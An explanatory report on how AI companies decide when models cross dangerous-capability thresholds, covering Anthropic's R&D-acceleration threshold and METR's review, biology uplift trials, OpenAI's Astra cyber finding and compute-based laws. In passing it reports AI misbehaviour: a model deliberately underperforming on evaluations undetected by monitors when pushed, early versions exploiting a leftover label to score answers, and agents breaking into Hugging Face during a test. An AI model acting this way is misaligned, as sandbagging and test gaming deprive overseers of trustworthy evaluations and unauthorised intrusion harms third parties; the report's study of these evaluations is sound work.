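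Some of Anthropic's evidence was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that, besides the survey, the company had relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR advised it to survey more people, offer finer-grained answer choices and report indicators that would change earlier.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July 2026. They included one known only as Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

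Anthropic now had a test with a cut-off for the first route, replacing the research staff. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a set of research problems that people at the company have already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic removed the problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could solve reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

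The test was a large improvement on asking 16 people for their opinion, because anyone inside the company could rerun it and get a similar answer. But it covers only part of research. A model that can work out why something failed may still be poor at deciding what to try next.

On the second route, Anthropic reported early signs that progress was speeding up, but "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had since done much to sustain the faster pace. It also called the threshold an early warning of the danger it has in mind, a year in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, that is about 3 to 10 times the normal pace, so a doubling would come before growth that fast, though perhaps not long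 before.

METR read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

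The public wording was therefore true but not very informative. Most people who read that progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 would not guess 1.97, and no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The researchers had seen the private data and broadly agreed about the risk, but could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

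### METR's estimate of the pace

METR published that review on 5 November, together with a broader assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers, surveys and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

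METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Each model has a score and a date, and the slope of a line through the scores shows how many points Anthropic gains per year. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025 and found that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9. An increase from 10 points a year to 19, for example, would give that figure.

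The result depends on how the analyst handles the data:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | METR's main analysis of AECI |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% interval, allowing only for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Estimates from other ways of analysing the same benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with other developers' models included |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgment, using redacted evidence as well |

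METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wide because the benchmark scores in the index have no natural unit. Somebody has to assume how difficulty is spread across the tasks before deciding whether a gain from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 140 to 150. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

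An index of general ability can also miss progress in the abilities that matter for research. Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, about a month's progress, but 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. If Anthropic is building models mainly to help its own researchers, AECI may understate how fast the models are improving at that job.

Bot Mutiny summarises two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. AECI may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make part of the later rise an illusion. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 is the better guide to Anthropic. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger.

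Another possibility was that Anthropic had made one big jump and then gone back to its old pace. If a company normally gains 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 9, it gains 19 points that year and 10 the next. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could make that case about Mythos from released models alone. Scores for newer internal models weakened the case because they continued along the steeper line, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders could not see those scores before METR's assessment, which makes it much harder to judge the threshold from public information.

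### How much of it was AI?

A faster pace meets the threshold only if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

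Anthropic's staff also answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. On average, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this fits her tenfold estimate well, and the formula above converts the 12-fold figure into a 2.2-fold speed-up of AI progress. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right given the record of such self-reports. The agreement is some evidence that a doubling is possible, but the polls could easily have given an average of 5 or 30.

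The 80% figure affects what "double" means. Suppose Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. Progress has doubled compared with the old trend, but it has risen by a factor of only 2 / 1.2, or 1.67, compared with what would have happened without AI. To double progress on that second comparison, Anthropic would need to reach about 2.7 times its old pace, which is near the top of METR's range.

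Version 3.1 makes the second comparison, and the July version adds the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If AI did not cause most of the faster progress in late 2025, and that pace lasted long enough to count, it could become the baseline and raise the threshold again. On METR's central figures, a strict reader of the policy could reasonably conclude in early November that Anthropic was close to the threshold but had not yet observed a doubling.

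Cotra read the same policy and METR's public assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She took no part in her METR colleagues' project and had not seen the redacted evidence. By her summary of the July wording, the test compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of the increase. On that reading, METR's estimate of about 2 is enough if March 2024 to October 2025 is the right baseline.

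Either way, the best estimate was almost exactly at the cut-off, and the uncertainty range ran from well below it to well above it. More benchmark scores would narrow that range a little, but would not determine which scale to use, which period to compare with, or how much of the change to credit to AI.

### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. According to Cotra, METR had to leave out its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says it also had to leave out its analysis of possible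 bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence is plausible. A description of how it made research faster could help a competitor a great deal, and publishing it could speed up the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. But the same reason will apply to nearly all good evidence about this threshold, since whatever best explains the acceleration is also what a rival would most like to copy. METR's access partly solves the problem, because METR has no shares to sell or model to release, and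 it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August report. Full publication would have let more people debate the answer but might not have settled it, because the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

The findings changed the minds of some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

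### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic announced its final decision in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared the three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
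- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving important risks out of a prospectus, which may be why the news appeared there first.

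The day before the final filing, Anthropic published the system card, or safety report, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to able to replace its research staff.

These two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the second route to the threshold concerns the pace of progress across many models and allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Suppose the company's pace is 1.8 times the baseline and it has good reason to think that the models now in development will raise this to 2.3. The system card would be right because no existing model has doubled the rate of progress, and the filing would also be right because the company expects a doubling.

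Mythos 5.2's benchmark scores reflect how productive Anthropic's researchers were while they were building it with the help of earlier models. Its own effect on research will show up only in the scores of its successors. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. If it had waited until the trend line clearly showed a doubling, the research responsible would have been months old, and Anthropic might already have been using still faster models internally. The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic decide sooner, but only by relying on a forecast.

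Outsiders can check that forecast even less well than the measurements. METR saw predictions of how future models would score but could not publish them. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also chooses the baseline and the measure of progress. If the pace a year from now is 1.6 times the baseline, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or Anthropic had expected the doubling later.

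## How do companies decide that a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards?

For biological and chemical weapons, companies have mostly tightened their safeguards when they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, without having shown that it had. For cyberattacks, OpenAI did find that its model Astra had reached the highest level in its framework. The evidence differs mainly because testers can safely let a model break into real software in a laboratory, but they can't let a novice build a real biological or chemical weapon.

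### From a threat scenario to a verdict

Companies usually start with a threat scenario, which describes the attacker, the harm they want to cause and the steps where they would most likely fail without AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, mentions three scenarios for known biological and chemical threats, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. OpenAI shares the details only with selected outsiders because publishing them might help someone carry out an attack. OpenAI has published outlines of its cyber scenarios: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

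Next come quick tests aimed at the steps that would probably stop the attacker. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails. It therefore gives its models four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compares their scores with those of experts. Astra is trained to refuse some of these questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

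| What the questions test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Little-known practical knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the test of practical knowledge only because OpenAI counted its refusals on 16 of the 60 questions as correct. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated. Most of the cut-offs are set at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the unpublished procedures, OpenAI tested only 12 experts, so that cut-off depends on how two or three people did. OpenAI does not say how many of the four tests a model has to pass.

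Specialists then question the model by hand, which is called red-teaming, to find out whether its advice would work and whether they can get around its refusals. The companies often give them a version with the refusals removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both versions of Astra. The slowest and most realistic step is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Finally, somebody has to weigh the evidence. For Astra's release, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided.

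### What counts as significant help?

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for known weapons at AI that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful assistance" to novices, and neither company gives a number for how much help counts.

Suppose 1,000 novices try to build a weapon using only the internet and 10 succeed, but 14 would succeed with AI. AI would raise the number of successes by 40%, which is alarming if each one could kill a great many people. But it would raise the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, and 986 novices would still fail. Careful people could disagree about whether this help is significant. AI might also save time without changing how many people succeed, and the wording doesn't make clear whether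 that counts.

Statistical significance alone can't show whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, because a large enough trial can detect a trivial effect and a small one can miss a dangerous effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed its thresholds.

### Acting before anyone knew

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. The announcement, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, called this "a precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold for ASL-3, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection for Opus 4, and for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

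Anthropic explained that the policy in force at the time required it to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. An uncertain result was therefore enough to require stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released its previous model, it warned that the next ones might need more protection, and it began preparing the safeguards before it knew whether they were necessary.

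The evidence included small trials in which novices planned how to acquire a weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To prevent theft of the model, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, so that copying a large model takes longer and staff have more chance of noticing.

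OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI was still using this reasoning 14 months later, when the Astra system card concluded that the company should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High. The card adds that laboratory trials may eventually change this conclusion.

### Novices in the laboratory

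*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave a randomly chosen half access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

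Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus, using a harmless substitute. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they finished about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

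Whether that result is reassuring depends on the cut-off. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. From a baseline of 6.6%, that increase would multiply the success rate by about 3.3, which is outside the range. But a company that considered a doubling significant could not rule one out, because a factor of 2 is well inside the range.

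The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

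The study may also have underestimated what a determined person could do with AI. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. On the other hand, the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and let people do the steps as separate tasks, which made the work easier than a real project.

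AI helped novices much more on computer tests than in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, some with a 13-hour time limit, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so the exact figure may not hold for other novices, but the difference from the laboratory results is large enough to matter. A company that relied only on computer tests would think its models help novices far more than the laboratory results suggest.

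AI alone often scored higher than novices using AI, so the novices were not getting as much out of it as they could. If people become better at using AI, uplift could rise without the models improving.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic described the results of a laboratory trial as ambiguous but did not name the trial. It may well have meant Active Site's, since one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic is a member. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new leading models came out while it was under way. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

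Anthropic called the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could establish whether they had passed it. This defeated one purpose of the policy. Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act too by showing them evidence that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic responded by relying less on fixed levels. Its new policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their safeguards keep the risk low, but leaves open how. This is more realistic given the state of the tests, but companies can disagree about what counts as a strong argument, so it matters more who judges it. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide. It promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for its own models, so the question it left open in 2025 now has little effect on what it does.

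In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, meaning new chemical or biological agents that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered AI that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires AI that can substitute for the scarce experts themselves, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

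Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat it is concerned about more closely, and ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic described it as a clarification. The new version is more precise because it identifies the team and the person the AI replaces. It also sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI of 2023, so the standard won't drift as models improve. But the new version may also be harder to meet. For example, the old wording might have covered a model that halved the time such a team needed, but the new wording would not if the team still had to recruit the specialist.

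The new threshold is no easier to test, because a direct trial would compare teams that have the AI with teams that have a specialist, and there are few specialists to recruit. The organiser who wrote for METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder than the trial with novices, and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

For now, companies can still use low scores to argue that a model has not reached this level. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction for its equivalent level, Critical, and Astra scored below the cut-off on all of them. OpenAI found the cut-offs difficult to set and consulted 14 outside experts for three of the tests. It is also retiring an older test, partly because some early versions of the model used a label that the testers had left in the software to work out how many answers were correct.

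Low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities are good evidence that a model is safe only if the model is trying. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. Because OpenAI pushed it to do so, this result doesn't show that Astra holds back in ordinary tests, but it does weaken any argument that a model is safe because it scored low.

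### How OpenAI reached a verdict on Astra

OpenAI could be more definite about cybersecurity, partly because a model can't fake a working attack. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it first warned that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra met that level, the first model to do so.

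A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The quick tests were not enough to show this. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it had probably seen some of them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

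The strongest evidence came from letting Astra attack real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools. They could supervise it for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a widely used browser's protections and could run its own code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

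These experiments are much more convincing than anything available for biology, because the attacks were on real targets, either worked or failed, and gave results in hours instead of months. The thresholds also require different kinds of evidence. A single success shows that a model can do something by itself, but to show that it helps people, testers need a second group without the model and enough successes in both groups to compare them.

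Even so, OpenAI had to use judgement. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, although Astra found flaws in other software too. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. The solved challenges included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader of the definition could have concluded that Astra was close to Critical but had not reached it. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experiments, which seems reasonable because they produced working attacks on hardened software.

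### What followed the warning

OpenAI introduced many of its safeguards after the warning in August, before it reached a verdict. It put Astra in more isolated test environments, encrypted the model, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also began monitoring every use of Astra with software. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

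The threshold was only one reason for these changes. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It is hard to tell how much the company would have slowed down because of the threshold alone.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical finding. At first it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It had trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra, so that it could stop the model if Astra began to act without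 authorisation. The Critical finding therefore led to restrictions and a short delay.

### How early should the alarm sound?

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and for each it aims to set a lower "alert threshold" on its tests as an early warning. A model that passes the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company starts preparing its response. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but the company sped up work on safeguards.

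The right margin between the alert threshold and the real one depends on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose the real threshold is a score of 80%, models gain five points a month, the company tests them every three months and safeguards take six months. A model just below the alert threshold at one test would gain 15 points before the next and another 30 while the company built the safeguards, so the alert threshold would have to be 45 points below the real one, at 35%. If models gained ten points a month, the margin would be 90 points, and the company should already be building safeguards even if its model scored zero.

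Anthropic found it difficult to set a safety buffer. Its original policy included one based on a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide that buffer. It had no way to predict confidently how much more capable a larger model would be, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

The METR post recommends that companies develop safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, since good classifiers probably take months to build and get better with use. Large trials, perhaps twice a year, would then check whether the quick tests were still a good guide. The proposal depends on companies being able to strengthen safeguards after release, which they can do for a model they run on their own computers but not for one that anybody can download.

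### The price of precaution

Acting without proof is a good rule when safeguards have only minor drawbacks. Anthropic's classifiers added moderately to its computing costs and sometimes blocked harmless questions, which was acceptable if there was a real chance that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon. If the company had waited for the laboratory trial, it would have gone without the protections for months, and the result would not have settled whether they were needed.

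The rule is harder to keep when safeguards are expensive. Anthropic considers its ASL-3 protections affordable, but it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company that had promised to meet that standard whenever it could not rule out a threshold might have to stop work because of an inconclusive test. This would give it good commercial reasons to demand proof first or to change the promise. Anthropic restructured its policy before reaching those higher levels, and gave the ambiguity of the evidence as one reason.

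Precaution also gives others little reason to follow. A rival can reply that "we cannot rule it out" reflects weak tests as much as a dangerous model, and Active Site's trial would support that reply. According to METR's post, the trial's results surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict them, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Working attacks on a browser and an operating system are much harder to dismiss. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers, who can check them, but it withheld the products' names while some systems might still be vulnerable, so everyone else had to take its word.

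## Would training compute or estimated risk be a better place to draw the line?

Neither can replace capability thresholds yet, though both can support them. A developer can count training compute before a model exists, but the count is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. A limit on estimated risk addresses the harm itself, but nobody can estimate an AI model's risk precisely enough to tell reliably whether it exceeds the limit.

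### The legal lines

Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute. They count it in operations (single steps of arithmetic), and 10^25 operations is ten trillion trillion.

| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | In force, with these duties applying since August 2025 |
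| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | The developer had to notify the government before training, and report its security measures and the results of red-teaming | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

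The European line creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. California's line is stricter in form. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a single model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

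An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### How well does compute track ability?

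The link between training compute and capability has become quite loose. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many used considerably less, and the figures include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

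SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if just one of its models had crossed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the figures were compatible with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having crossed it. But a company must publish transparency reports only for its frontier models, so some very capable models may be exempt. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company could release an equally capable model without publishing anything about it.

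A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability over time, mainly because algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, after about 15 months and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

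A fixed compute line can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that set the line at 10^25 operations. He expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His complaint is compatible with Kaplan's figures, because more unremarkable models will pass 10^25 as training runs grow, even while dangerous abilities become possible with less compute. Lawmakers would have to lower the line about sixfold a year to track a particular ability, but raise it as training runs grow to cover only the leading companies. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 partly on the condition that the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

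Computation at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and risk. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 10% of its attempts, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack works. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs the model 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20), with no change in the model's training compute. Reasoning models also spend more computation on each answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up began roughly when these models appeared and companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

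Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers could measure this early in place of compute, and it would catch improvements from better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But it would miss the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

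Those comparisons are rough, since the testers used different settings for different models. More important, Kaplan expects that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could make their models harder to align. The alternative he prefers is mostly a return to capability thresholds. It would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems, with independent evaluators working inside the companies.

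### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually concede that compute is a poor measure of risk. Koessler and colleagues, for example, call it a "very imperfect proxy" and would use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, not to decide whether a company may release one. Compute is useful for that choice because a developer can forecast it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model's abilities.

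California's criteria for revising its definitions also favour compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three practical aims: developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two, but on the third only if outsiders can see a company's records. Nesov, for example, first guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after Kaplan's post thought that several had probably taken less than 10^26.

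Compute may also remain a useful filter for longer than the sixfold figure implies, because many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If many improvements work like this, a small developer who copies them will save less compute than the leading companies did, and dangerous abilities will reach small projects more slowly.

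How low to set a filter depends on what it triggers. The line can be low if crossing it requires only a form and a few days of tests, because false alarms then do little harm. If crossing it brings audits and expensive security, a low line will burden many developers of harmless models. As Koessler and colleagues observe, the EU combined a lower line than the American order with more extensive duties, so it has more reason to correct for false alarms, which its rebuttable presumption allows it to do.

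Compute thresholds matter most in proposals for international agreements, because inspectors can find large clusters of chips more easily than they can test secret models. BackslashN worried that Kaplan's figures undermine such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would let companies publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, a hidden project could use a smaller cluster. Nesov replied that this concern depends on how much compute the *dangerous* abilities need. He guessed that training a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods.

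The final training run may be the wrong thing to count for AI research, because companies also use a great deal of computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, and concludes that the case for limiting research compute is stronger. A regulator who wanted to slow AI research would probably do better to count research compute, though this would be harder because the same chips can run experiments one day and serve customers the next.

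### The case for limiting risk directly

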